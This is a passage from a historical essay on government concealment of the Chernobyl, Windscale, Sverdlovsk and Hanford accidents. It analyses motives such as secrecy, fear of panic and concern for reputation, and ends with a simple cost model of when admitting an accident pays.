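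The reported death toll of two was accurate for the first day, but few people believed it. An American intelligence memo that the National Security Archive published called it "preposterous". In Ukraine, police informers heard people talk of as many as 600 deaths.

With little official information available, foreign news agencies reported whatever they could find. BTA's *Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster Reaches 40-Year Mark* (2026), which reprints dispatches from the Bulgarian agency's confidential bulletins, includes a UPI report of about 2,000 dead, based on a telephone interview with a Kyiv resident. In another dispatch, a Dutch radio amateur had picked up a message that two reactors had melted down. Neither story was true, but readers had little reason to trust the official version.

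According to the same bulletins, two officials from the Soviet trade mission in Cologne asked a German nuclear specialist on Tuesday 29 April how to put out the fire, and Moscow asked the Swedes for similar advice. But the next day the Politburo instructed its ambassadors to tell Western governments that the Soviet Union did not need help at that stage. On 5 May Yeltsin, who had attended the meeting on 28 April, told a reporter in Hamburg that there had been "no delay in transmitting information".

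No treaty at the time required the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours about the accident, so its leaders broke no formal rule by waiting until Tuesday to inform other governments officially. A treaty requiring such notice soon followed.

### A parade and a speech

The Politburo's working group on Chernobyl seriously considered evacuating Kyiv, a city of more than two million people about 130 kilometres from the plant, if conditions grew worse. The May Day parade still went ahead there, with children marching, although the authorities knew radiation was above the permitted level. Dworaczek thinks the parade was meant to signal that life was normal. On the same day, the working group put off a press conference until it had more facts, but sent Soviet journalists to report that life near the plant was continuing as usual. Twenty years later, Gorbachev said the leadership should have cancelled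 the parades and had feared causing panic in a big city.

People in Kyiv still panicked. Gubarev blamed this chiefly on a lack of information, more about radiation in the city than about the accident itself. No Ukrainian leader had gone on radio or television to explain the situation, and when he asked why, officials kept telling him they had received no instructions from the centre. Then word got out that senior officials were sending their families away, and a thousand people queued at the Ukrainian party headquarters' ticket office.

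In the region around the city, by contrast, the party secretary, Hryhoriy Revenko, regularly told his district officials what was really happening, and Gubarev saw no comparable panic there. This is one journalist's impression, and city and country people may simply have behaved differently, but it counts against the main reason the leaders gave each other for saying so little. On the evening of 5 May, nine days after the explosion, the Ukrainian health ministry first advised people around Kyiv to avoid leafy vegetables and spend less time outdoors.

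Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, when he told television viewers that this was the first time the country had really faced nuclear energy out of control (Gorbachev, 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*). Six days earlier, the Politburo had taken note of a memo from the head of the state farming committee on how to save farm produce from the contaminated land around Chernobyl. The memo drew on experience from the "East Urals radioactive trace", the strip of land contaminated by the Kyshtym explosion in 1957.

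## Who was harmed because the warning never came?

The farm memo that reached the Politburo in May 1986 drew on almost thirty years of research in the Urals, but it was little help with the most urgent danger on farms near Chernobyl, radioactive iodine in milk. The waste that exploded at Mayak was so old that its iodine had already decayed, but the burning reactor at Chernobyl released fresh iodine, and people had only days to protect themselves.

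### Milk and antibiotics

Radioactive iodine-131 settles on grass, and cows that eat the grass pass it into their milk within a day or two. The body collects iodine in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. A child's thyroid is smaller than an adult's, so it gets a much larger dose from the same glass of milk. Families can avoid most of this dose by giving up fresh milk for a few weeks, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Tablets of ordinary iodine also help, because they fill the gland and leave little room for the radioactive kind, but they work well only if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it.

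The Soviet announcements about Chernobyl on 28 and 29 April 1986 did not tell people to take iodine or avoid contaminated milk. When the Ukrainian health ministry first gave public advice, on 5 May, more than half of the iodine-131 released on the first day had decayed, and many children had been drinking the milk when it was most dangerous. In Poland, where the government had its own radiation measurements, health workers began giving out iodine on 29 April and reached more than 10 million children within days.

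By 2015, doctors had diagnosed about 19,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 in 1986 and lived in Belarus, Ukraine or the most contaminated parts of Russia. The United Nations radiation committee, UNSCEAR, estimated that the Chernobyl accident caused about a quarter of them, or nearly 5,000, though the true share could be much lower or higher. Few of these patients died, because thyroid cancer is usually treatable. A prompt warning could probably have prevented a large share of the cases the accident caused, because milk was the main source of the dose. It could not have prevented all of them, since some children breathed in radioactive iodine before anyone could have warned them, and some families would have ignored the advice.

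Officials could have protected many children without admitting anything. Monitors around Mayak had bought up contaminated produce, and Soviet dairies could have turned contaminated milk into cheese or powder and stored it until the radioactive iodine decayed. But many rural families drank milk from their own cows, and only an open warning would have reached them.

Doctors have more time to protect people who have inhaled anthrax. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people start taking them before they fall ill and continue for weeks. After letters containing anthrax powder went through the American mail in 2001, health officials offered about 10,000 people a long course of antibiotics, and nobody who took it is known to have developed the disease.

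In Sverdlovsk, the victims' symptoms most often began nine or ten days after the release. If the commander of Compound 19 had told the city's doctors about it on 3 April, they could have treated people downwind before most of the victims fell ill. Instead, the doctors had to work out for themselves that the disease was anthrax, which they confirmed only on 11 April.

Because officials blamed infected meat, health workers gave antibiotics to the wrong people. Meselson's team described how they visited patients' homes, disinfected the kitchens and gave the families the antibiotic tetracycline. This would have been sensible if the families had shared infected meat. But the ten patients from the ceramics factory had probably inhaled the spores at work, so their 440 or so colleagues in the same building needed antibiotics more than the patients' families did. The city's vaccination campaign was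 useful whatever the cause, but a vaccine takes weeks to give much protection. No one can say how many of the 66 known dead would have survived if officials had told the truth.

### How a shutdown could raise the power

Chernobyl also involved a missing technical lesson. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Operators control it with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they push all the rods in. In an RBMK, most of the rods entered from above, through channels filled with water. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so the designers hung a length of graphite, which absorbs very few, below each absorbing rod. When the operators raised a rod, the graphite took its place and kept the water out, so raising the rod strengthened the reaction more.

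The graphite was too short to fill the seven-metre-high core. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite hung in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, which could speed up the chain reaction there for a few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

One rod made little difference. The danger came when operators had raised nearly all of them, because an emergency shutdown then pushed graphite into the bottom of the core in many channels at once. Engineers kept track of this with the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 findings the IAEA published, cited calculations made after the accident:

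| Reactivity margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slowed the chain reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | Slowed it only weakly in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Sped it up for the first eight seconds |

On the night of the accident, the margin was well below 15. Two other conditions made a surge more dangerous. The top and bottom halves of the core were running almost independently, so power could rise quickly in the bottom half alone. The reactor also tended to gain power as its cooling water boiled, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, and the added power then produced more steam.

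### Who knew about the rods

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, at Leningrad, released radioactive material. The operators had let the margin fall well below 15 rods beforehand. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. In 1976, however, nuclear industry experts discussed the reactor's safety, and the Kurchatov Institute, the country's main nuclear research centre, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, which nobody built until after Chernobyl. Shteynberg's commission concluded that these experts had understood that the design caused the accident.

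The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication, but Shteynberg's commission was harsher, stating that the people in charge of RBMK plants "were not informed of the real causes". If officials knew that the published cause was wrong and did not correct it, this was concealment. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, so he had reason to sympathise with its operators, but his commission could cite the experts' recommendations of 1976. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons and Chernobyl to the Energy Ministry, so default secrecy alone may explain why the lesson did not reach Chernobyl.

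The flaw in the rods was less of a secret. In February 1977 the chief designer proposed offsetting the effect by having some shorter rods enter from below during an emergency shutdown. Most RBMK units, including the one that exploded, never got this change. After the 1983 tests at Ignalina and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, physicists proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could raise fully until they were redesigned.

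The reactor's scientific manager called the effect extremely dangerous. He said that if a reactor had dropped to half power after losing a turbine, for example, an emergency shutdown might speed up the chain reaction. He added, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations."

The chief designer had promised the RBMK plants a restriction that would have allowed no more than 150 fully raised rods and kept the others at least half a metre inside the core. The plants never adopted it, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposal was also weak, because, as Shteynberg's commission pointed out, a reactor could comply with a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

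Somebody at Chernobyl must therefore have known about the flaw more than two years before the accident, but the operators on shift apparently did not. They thought the margin mattered for keeping the power even across the core, and did not know that a low margin made the reactor more unstable or that the shutdown system could make things worse. They probably did not know what the margin was either, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. No rule prohibited running the reactor at low power, and they began the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700.

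If the operators had known what the designers knew, they would probably have called off the test. They had already broken the 15-rod rule, but people are more likely to break a rule they think just keeps the power even than one they know stops the shutdown button from destroying the reactor. Less than six weeks after the accident, Soviet officials announced that operators would have to keep a margin of at least 30 rods and leave nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Existing reactors could adopt both limits, and engineers had suggested similar ones in 1983.

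Ending official secrecy might not have been enough. The designers had the lesson and failed to act on it, so telling them again would have achieved little. Openness would have helped mainly by involving people with no stake in the design. Soviet scientists gave foreign experts the positions of the rods in August 1986, and Western analysts then worked out the graphite effect, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. If foreign analysts had received similar data about Leningrad, they might have found the flaw years earlier.

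The IAEA's advisers thought the rods probably caused the final surge, but they could not be certain. In a reactor this unstable, a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have caused much the same accident. Still, a serious investigation of the Leningrad accident would probably have exposed the instability as well as the flaw in the rods. If it had prevented the explosion, it would also have prevented the thyroid cancers.

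### Explosive waste at Hanford

Hanford, which also stored plutonium waste in underground tanks, is the clearest test of whether Kyshtym's technical lesson could have helped another country. The plant was short of tank space in the 1950s, so from 1953 to early 1958 workers added sodium ferrocyanide and nickel sulphate to the waste. The chemicals formed a solid that carried radioactive caesium to the bottom of the tanks, and workers then drained the remaining liquid into the ground. The process used about 140 tonnes of ferrocyanide.

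The tanks also contained a lot of sodium nitrate. Ferrocyanide can burn using the oxygen from nitrate, much as acetate did at Mayak. But the mixture explodes only if it is concentrated, dry and heated to at least 250 °C, according to *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue* by Cash, Meacham and colleagues.

In November 1984 L. L. Burger, of the government's Pacific Northwest Laboratory, finished a report on the danger. He described a worst-case explosion equal to 36 tons of TNT. He considered it highly improbable, but wrote that too little was known about the tanks to rule out a violent reaction. The laboratory did not release the report until the summer of 1989.

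The Energy Department told the public about the danger but understated it. Its 1987 environmental study of Hanford listed a ferrocyanide explosion as the worst accident that could happen during waste disposal. The study assumed that radioactive material would escape through the tank's filters and that people outside the site would receive about as much radiation as they got from ordinary sources.

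The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress had created in 1988 to oversee nuclear weapons plants, was the first outside body to press the department. Its *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (27 March 1990) described an explosion in the older tanks as unlikely and becoming less likely as the waste lost its radioactivity. But the board was unsure what the tanks contained. It asked for continuous monitoring, alarms and a plan for responding to them.

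Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, warned in *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990) that an explosion would blow a large hole in the top of the tank and the earth above it. People outside the site could inhale enough radioactive material for a lifetime dose of up to 7.3 rem, about what an average American receives in 20 years. Independent experts appointed by the department agreed that more radioactive dust could escape than the 1987 study had assumed, but lacked the data to calculate a dose.

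The GAO also questioned the department's reassuring temperature readings. The hottest reading in a ferrocyanide tank was 57 °C, far below 230 °C, the lowest temperature at which the mixture had reacted in a laboratory. But each tank was 23 metres across and had thermometers along only one vertical line, so hotter places could have gone undetected.

Accounts differ on whether anyone deliberately hid the danger. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman, 1990) reported that an internal investigation found officials and contractors had known since the 1970s that the tanks could explode, but had neither told their superiors nor fixed the problem. The head of the investigation blamed complacency and poor management. A vice president of Westinghouse Hanford, which ran the site, called the findings unbalanced and denied that there was "a plot to keep this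 material quiet". The evidence fits neglect better than deliberate concealment, but the five-year delay in releasing Burger's report kept a useful warning from the public.

The department spent six years studying the problem. Cash and colleagues describe how researchers made imitation waste and tried to set it alight. Dry mixtures with less than 15 per cent ferrocyanide would not keep burning, and even the mixture with the most ferrocyanide went out if it contained 12 per cent water. Samples from the tanks then showed that most of the ferrocyanide was gone, broken down by decades of heat, radiation and alkaline chemicals. The researchers knew they had sampled the right waste because it still contained the nickel that workers had added with the ferrocyanide. The remaining waste was too dilute to sustain a reaction, even if it dried out and became very hot, and the department closed the issue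 in December 1996.

Ferrocyanide was only one of the dangers. Alvarez (2005), in *Reducing the Risks of High-Level Radioactive Wastes at Hanford*, writes that the government put 60 tanks on a watch list and announced in 2001 that it had resolved all the safety issues. Two years later, one of the tanks it had declared safe had again trapped enough hydrogen to create a fire risk.

### Would an earlier Soviet admission have helped?

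American officials had reason to worry about their own tanks long before 1989, but they had discounted both Medvedev's account and the Oak Ridge study. In 1982, Soran and Stillman still rejected the claim that a waste accident had occurred. A year later, without any Soviet admission, the department's own studies of waste disposal revived its concern about ferrocyanide. Officials who had dismissed the earlier evidence might well have dismissed a vague admission too.

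If the department had known in 1987, from a detailed Soviet admission, that the Mayak explosion threw off the tank's concrete lid, it would have struggled to defend the assumption that an explosion at Hanford would vent through the filters.

An admission in 1957 might have helped even more, because Hanford was still adding ferrocyanide to its tanks when the Mayak tank exploded. From 1966 to 1976, Hanford heated waste in three ferrocyanide tanks to evaporate the water. Temperatures reached 125 °C, well below the danger point, and the heat helped by destroying the ferrocyanide. But engineers who had read an honest account of Mayak would probably have checked the chemistry more carefully before drying the waste.

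No known document shows that the Soviet admission of June 1989 prompted the American reviews. The laboratory released Burger's report that same summer, which suggests a connection, but neither the safety board's recommendation nor the GAO report mentions Kyshtym. The board's members first heard about the tanks at their confirmation hearing, and the GAO was working for a congressional subcommittee that had asked about Hanford's waste.

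The Soviet figures gave critics better arguments. In December 1989, *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, used them to attack the department's claims about Savannah River, another plutonium site. The department maintained that if a tank there exploded, only one gallon out of about a million would become airborne. According to the article, the Kyshtym data made this very hard to believe.

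Senator John Glenn also compared Hanford with Kyshtym at a hearing in July 1990. Leo Duffy, who ran the department's waste programme and had recently visited Kyshtym, replied that Hanford was "quite different" because its waste was too cool to explode. Later studies supported him on ferrocyanide, but at the time of the hearing the department had taken core samples from only two of the tanks thought to contain it.

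## Was fear of looking careless the real motive?

Officials who hide an accident to avoid looking bad rarely record that motive, so historians usually have to infer it from what the officials hid, from whom and for how long. In two sets of documents, officials come unusually close to stating it. One set concerns a fire at Windscale, a British plutonium plant, less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion. The other comes from a July 1986 Politburo session on the causes of the Chernobyl accident.

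### What to expect from each motive

If officials were simply secretive by default, they would have kept quiet about everything at a military site, including mishaps that embarrassed nobody, and would not have needed a cover story. A government hiding a treaty breach needs one, preferably one that blames a natural cause, and has to maintain it for as long as the treaty matters. Fear of panic can explain silence while people are in danger, but it does not easily explain hiding the cause months later.

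We would expect a government worried about its reputation to hide civilian accidents as well as military ones. We would also expect it to keep hiding the cause after admitting the accident, because the cause shows who was at fault. If it cannot escape all blame, it will probably prefer to blame a few employees rather than its technology or the people who run the industry.

Under Soviet censorship, silence alone is weak evidence of motive. The facts officials still hid after admitting an accident are better evidence, because by then the officials had decided to say something.

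### The fire at Windscale

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a large block of graphite with channels that held cans of uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, fans blew two tons of air a second through the graphite and up a chimney more than 120 metres high.

In a reactor like this, neutrons knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, which stores energy. The energy can come out suddenly as heat, so the staff at Windscale regularly warmed the graphite to release it under control. They began one of these releases on 7 October 1957. Parts of the graphite kept their energy, so the staff heated the reactor again, and the temperature rose faster than they expected. Batten writes in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (2011) that a can burst and the uranium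 caught fire in the cooling air. Filters at the top of the chimney caught much of the radioactivity, but about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped.

Britain had no limit for radioactive iodine in milk, so on 12 October, two days after the fire, the plant's health physicists set one at 0.1 microcuries per litre. Local samples had reached 0.8. That evening, police and the Milk Marketing Board woke farmers to stop them sending out their milk, and *The Times* reported the ban on 14 October. By the next day it covered about 200 square miles (520 square kilometres) and some 600 farms. Most farmers could sell milk again by the end of the month, but on the coast the ban lasted until 23 November.

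This was a much better warning than Soviet families got in 1986. It still came late for anyone outdoors near the plant, and a local MP complained that the public had heard nothing for almost 24 hours. According to Hansard (1957), Prime Minister Harold Macmillan replied on 12 November that radioactivity "in the air or on the ground" had never approached a level that might put the public at risk. His answer did not mention milk, which was the main danger.

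Batten describes how the government explained so little about the ban that many farmers suspected a cover-up. When they asked about compensation, the agriculture ministry told its regional officials to read out a prepared text and refuse to interpret it. The ministry and the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, were trying to limit claims, so some of what looked like concern for reputation may have been concern about money. The chocolate maker Rowntree was more candid in asking to destroy a product made with the affected milk "as discreetly as possible", so that nobody would associate its name with radioactivity, although the product posed no direct health risk.

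### Macmillan and the Penney report

Sir William Penney, who led the design of Britain's nuclear weapons, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people at Windscale and finished in nine days, according to the journal that reprinted Penney's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957* (2017).

The report arrived as Macmillan was returning from Washington. The United States had ended its nuclear partnership with Britain in 1946, and President Eisenhower had now agreed to ask Congress to restore it. Sun, an engineer at the site (now called Sellafield), quotes Macmillan's reaction that publishing the report to the world, and especially to the Americans, might "put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". Macmillan had all copies recalled.

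He did not write that he was afraid of looking careless, but it is hard to see what else he could have meant. Military secrecy would explain keeping the report from the Soviet Union, but not a special worry about the Americans, who had built a hydrogen bomb before Britain did. Congress was more likely to hesitate over sharing weapons secrets with a country that had just caused a fire in its own reactor.

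Macmillan said something similar in public. On 29 October the opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, urged him to publish the report or hold another inquiry. Macmillan answered, as Hansard records, that he was also interested in maintaining "the tremendous, unique reputation of our scientists".

Macmillan also had British voters to think about. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a television news report, states that he ordered a rewrite after warnings that Penney's version would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. The environmental group Bellona believes he feared that a loss of confidence would delay British nuclear weapons. These accounts disagree about whose opinion mattered most to him, but in all of them he was protecting the nuclear programme's reputation.

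The Cabinet discussed the accident on 6 November (The National Archives, 1957). Two days later the government published a White Paper, an official statement to Parliament, which included a less technical version of Penney's findings prepared by his own committee. Macmillan promised the Commons "the fullest possible information" and announced further committees to deal with weaknesses in the Authority's organisation (Hansard). An MP pointed out the value of reactor exports to the country, and Macmillan assured the House that such an accident could not happen at the new civilian power stations. In the House of Lords, one speaker called the published account "very frank" (Hansard). Penney's original report stayed secret until January 1988.

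It is less clear how much the public missed. When the papers came out, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, said they contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire, according to Hansard (1988). He counted about 70 published reports on the accident but confirmed that the government was still withholding some papers. Parkinson had an interest in playing down the affair, but if he was right, Macmillan hid the severity of Penney's criticism rather than the basic facts. The motive is unusually well documented, but the concealment was fairly mild.

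The government also did not try to make everyone at Windscale look careful. In December 1957 the staff's union complained to Macmillan about the official account. According to *Accident at Windscale* (1957), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the union's leader alleged that the scientist blamed for the fatal decision had not been there when it was made, and that nobody had yet found the main cause. Lowry (2017) cites an obituary of Tom Tuohy, the manager who worked out how to put out the fire, which says that British officials let the Americans think Tuohy's staff were to blame. The story is second-hand, but blaming the staff would have made sense as a way to protect the programme, because Congress might forgive a mistake by a few operators more easily than a badly run industry.

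Default secrecy also played a part. The fire released polonium, and *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the government did not tell radiological health officials because doing so would have revealed how Britain made its hydrogen bomb. According to a government answer in Hansard, Authority scientists had mentioned polonium in two papers in 1958, one of them in *Nature*, although the article describes the release as a 26-year secret. Readers who knew where to look could find the facts in print, as they could in the Soviet ecology papers that Zhores Medvedev used.

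Windscale also had an unplanned release of strontium-90 earlier in 1957. A member of the House of Lords said in 1989 that it had affected more than 800 farms and that the government had concealed it, and the minister who replied confirmed the release (Hansard, 1989). If the charge of concealment is right, the government hid one accident at the plant and disclosed another within months. It had much the same reasons for embarrassment both times, but it could hardly have hidden the later accident while stopping the milk from 600 farms.

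### What the Politburo heard in July 1986

On 3 July 1986, Boris Shcherbina, who had led the government commission at Chernobyl, reported to the Politburo on the causes of the accident. According to the National Security Archive's translation of the record, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), he said that the operators' mistakes were the main cause, but that serious flaws in the reactor, including the design of its control rods, had made them worse. The commission's experts had concluded that the RBMK did not meet modern safety requirements and that international inspectors would "ostracize" it. Shcherbina called these reactors "potentially dangerous" and wanted to stop planning new ones. He also said that the measures under way would help "regain the reputation of the national nuclear power industry".

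Alexander Meshkov objected, insisting that the RBMK reactor was safe if its operators followed the rules. He was first deputy head of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the country's nuclear weapons and had designed the RBMK. When Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride, Meshkov replied that he was defending "the pride of the nuclear energy industry". Few officials have admitted a reputational motive so openly. But Gorbachev was furious, and the Politburo dismissed Meshkov.

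*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), written by Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, shows that the session also covered what to tell foreigners. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said foreign experts had evidently modelled the accident already and asked whether the Soviet Union should now "present lies to the IAEA." Gorbachev was worried about the political damage and complained that people were using the accident to discredit Soviet science. Still, he wanted to inform the IAEA and the world honestly, and said that "openness would be a great victory for us." He also told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the session.

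The public statement later that month was much narrower than Shcherbina's report. According to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, it blamed plant workers for "a series of gross breaches" of the operating rules. The Politburo also announced that it had sacked four senior officials, including Meshkov and the deputy director of the institute that designed the reactor. The deputy director's dismissal might have suggested to readers that the operators were not solely at fault.

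### What the Soviet experts said in Vienna

The IAEA held its conference on the accident in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. Valery Legasov, a leading nuclear scientist who had attended the Politburo session, headed the Soviet delegation. His team revealed a great deal, including the reactor's tendency to gain power as its water boiled and the positions of the rods before the explosion. But it did not disclose the flaw in the rods, which Shcherbina had described to the Politburo less than eight weeks earlier.

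The agency's advisers based their first report, INSAG-1, largely on the Soviet account. In INSAG-7, their revision of 1992, they wrote that it would have been different if they had known about the rods. The IAEA advisers also withdrew or changed several charges against the operators:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed |
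| They broke procedures by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could permit this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than INSAG-1 had indicated |

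The first charge is particularly suspicious. Soviet experts told the advisers about the 700-megawatt rule in the week after the conference. But Shcherbina had told the Politburo in July that "now a regulation is established" requiring operators to shut the reactor down at that level, which suggests the rule was new. The experts may have confused the old rules with the new ones, or knowingly accused the operators of breaking a rule that officials wrote after the accident.

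*Chernobyl*, a 1992 article by Shlyakhter and Wilson on Soviet secrecy, cites the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who heard Legasov tell the Soviet Academy of Sciences that he had not lied in Vienna but "did not tell the whole truth". Another delegate, Vladimir Demin, had removed about six pages on contamination in Belorussia and Russia from the official report. Demin said Legasov had told him to, and Legasov said he was following orders from higher up.

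In Vienna, the delegation may have been sincere in emphasizing the operators' mistakes, even though it left out the rods. Shcherbina's commission had also put those mistakes first, in a secret report that it did not write to impress foreigners. In 1992 the advisers still thought the operators had made critical errors, above all by changing the test as they went along.

Officials also had practical reasons to avoid the subject of the rods. According to Chernyaev, a safety official told the Politburo that about 40 per cent of Soviet nuclear power stations used this type of reactor, the RBMK. Admitting that an emergency shutdown could make one explode would have brought demands to close them all. Some of the people explaining the accident also had their own work to defend. Legasov was a senior figure at the Kurchatov Institute, which was the scientific adviser on the RBMK, and he had told the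 Politburo that he was personally to blame for not keeping watch on the reactor.

Concern for reputation is still the most likely reason for the omission, because the Politburo had heard how inspectors would judge the reactor. Gorbachev had already wanted to protect the image of Soviet reactor equipment in April. But the published excerpts from the July session contain no order to leave out the rods, so it is an inference that this concern shaped the Vienna account.

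### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk by the same tests

Default secrecy explains almost all of the silence about Kyshtym. Mayak's managers had also kept quiet about the dumping in the Techa river, and Moscow issued no cover story. Soviet leaders may well have feared looking careless in 1957, but the secrecy rules would have kept the accident quiet anyway.

The Politburo session of July 1986 provides more evidence for this. Chernyaev recorded a complaint about the "super-secretiveness" of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran Mayak. Filipp Bobkov of the KGB mentioned a contaminated lake near Chelyabinsk and warned that a hurricane or tornado there would be a tragedy for the whole region. Gorbachev then called for an end to secrecy about anything that was "not a specifically military issue". That exception clearly covered Mayak, and the government did not admit the 1957 explosion for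 another three years.

The Soviet authorities falsely blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on a natural source, infected meat, as one would expect from a government hiding a treaty breach. But this story also made them look careless, since it depended on people selling infected meat without veterinary checks. A government that cared mainly about seeming competent would probably have chosen a more flattering lie. Still, looking careless about meat was much less damaging than admitting that the army had killed dozens of citizens with anthrax, so reputation may have mattered too.

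The treaty better explains why Moscow defended the story than how the story began. The warnings about meat began almost a year before the American accusation. At first, officials at the military facility may mainly have been protecting themselves, while local doctors may have believed the story. Concern about the treaty could also explain Russia's later retreat from Yeltsin's admission, because the treaty is still in force.

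### Was it just the Soviet system?

Another explanation is that closed political systems hide accidents out of habit, whatever their leaders fear in a particular case. Shlyakhter and Wilson argue that Soviet society was divided into compartments that hardly communicated, and that this kind of secrecy was older than the Soviet Union. They describe a late seventeenth-century letter in which a British embassy official complained about Russian secrecy and limits on travel. When the letter circulated in London in 1950, it seemed to describe what visiting scientists had just experienced.

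Their best evidence is what the government hid from its own citizens after Chernobyl. It classified the report its experts had presented in Vienna, which Americans could read but Soviet citizens could not. It banned the publication of unauthorised radiation measurements until 1990 and forbade doctors in Ukraine and Belorussia to mention radiation in their diagnoses. In May 1986 officials stopped private individuals in Belorussia from urging children not to drink milk, saying this might cause panic. In a 1988 letter published by the National Security Archive, Sakharov told Gorbachev that it made no sense for foreigners to know more about the disaster than Soviet citizens did.

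A government worried mainly about its image abroad would have told its own people more than it told foreigners. Legasov gave a different reason in December 1987, when Wilson asked him why officials had waited several days to tell the people of Kyiv about the accident. He said it was important not to confuse the public with something you do not yet understand yourself. Wilson found that many honourable people in the Soviet Union shared this view because they feared panic more than anything else.

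The comparison with Britain partly supports this explanation. Macmillan had at least as clear a reason as Gorbachev to hide embarrassing facts, but he had to answer MPs' questions within three weeks of the fire. Farmers complained to the newspapers, and the staff's union publicly disputed the official account. Although he could withhold a report, Macmillan could not have kept the fire secret for long.

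Habit is a weaker explanation for the Soviet delegation's conduct in Vienna. The delegation gave foreigners more information than any Soviet government had released before, yet left out one of the reactor's most embarrassing flaws. Shlyakhter and Wilson also write that bureaucrats "in all countries" like to hide their incompetence in secrecy, so their explanation itself depends partly on concern for reputation.

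Officials in both countries feared for their reputations, but the Soviet system let them hide far more. At military sites, secrecy rules often made a decision to hide an accident unnecessary. The evidence that reputation mattered is strongest for what officials left out after they had admitted an accident, and weakest for Kyshtym, which they did not admit for 32 years:

| Case | Most likely motive | Evidence for a reputational motive |
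|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Default secrecy | Weak: the same silence covered everything at Mayak |
| Windscale, 1957 (the Penney report) | Reputation, especially with Congress | Strong: Macmillan wrote down his worry, though he hid fairly little |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Hiding a treaty breach | Weak: the cover story itself admitted poor meat inspection |
| Chernobyl, April and May 1986 | Fear of panic, habitual secrecy and reputation | Moderate: Gorbachev wanted to protect the image of Soviet reactors |
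| Chernobyl, August 1986 (the Vienna account) | Reputation, along with careers and the power supply | Fairly strong: the Politburo knew about the rods, but no known order explains the omission |

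## When does it pay a state to admit an accident?

A government can sometimes protect its reputation better by admitting an accident than by hiding it. If the truth comes out later, people blame the government both for the accident and for lying about it, which usually harms its reputation more than an early admission would have. Whether hiding an accident is worth the risk therefore depends largely on the chance of discovery.

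### The cost of discovery

Suppose a state loses 10 by admitting an accident, in whatever units its leaders use to add up lost trade, prestige and support at home. If it hides the accident, it loses 30 if someone exposes it and nothing otherwise. When the chance of exposure is q, a state that hides the accident loses 30q on average, which is less than 10 only if q is below one third.

Different costs move this threshold:

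| Situation | Cost of admission | Cost of discovery | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 1/3 |
| Other countries punish honest reporters more | 20 | 30 | 2/3 |
| Other countries punish concealment more | 10 | 60 | 1/6 |
| Admission also brings foreign help worth 7 | 3 | 30 | 1/10 |

If other countries treat an honest report as harshly as a lie, a state never loses by hiding.

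This calculation does not include harm to people abroad. Suppose the chance of discovery is one fifth and a prompt warning would spare the neighbours harm worth 100. The state loses 6 on average if it hides the accident and 10 if it admits it, so hiding saves it 4 while its neighbours lose 100. Harm to its own citizens counts only as far as its leaders care about them or have to answer to them.

A state also has more reason to hide an accident if discovery is likely to come late. The Soviet government kept the Kyshtym explosion secret for almost 32 years. If leaders discount future harm by 5 per cent a year, 30 units of harm in 30 years' time count for about 7 today. Hiding the accident then seems better to them than an admission that causes 10 units of harm now, even if discovery is certain. Leaders who expect to be dead or retired by then may ignore the later harm altogether.

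A state can also weigh disclosure separately for each fact, which helps to explain why some admissions are partial. The Politburo had almost no chance of hiding the fallout from Chernobyl, and it soon announced the accident. But instruments in Sweden could not detect the flaw in the control rods, and the Soviet delegation left it out of its account in Vienna.

As far as anyone knows, Soviet officials did not make such calculations. The model also does not cover states that keep accidents secret by default, because then nobody weighs admitting an accident against hiding it.

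### Why silence can give a secret away

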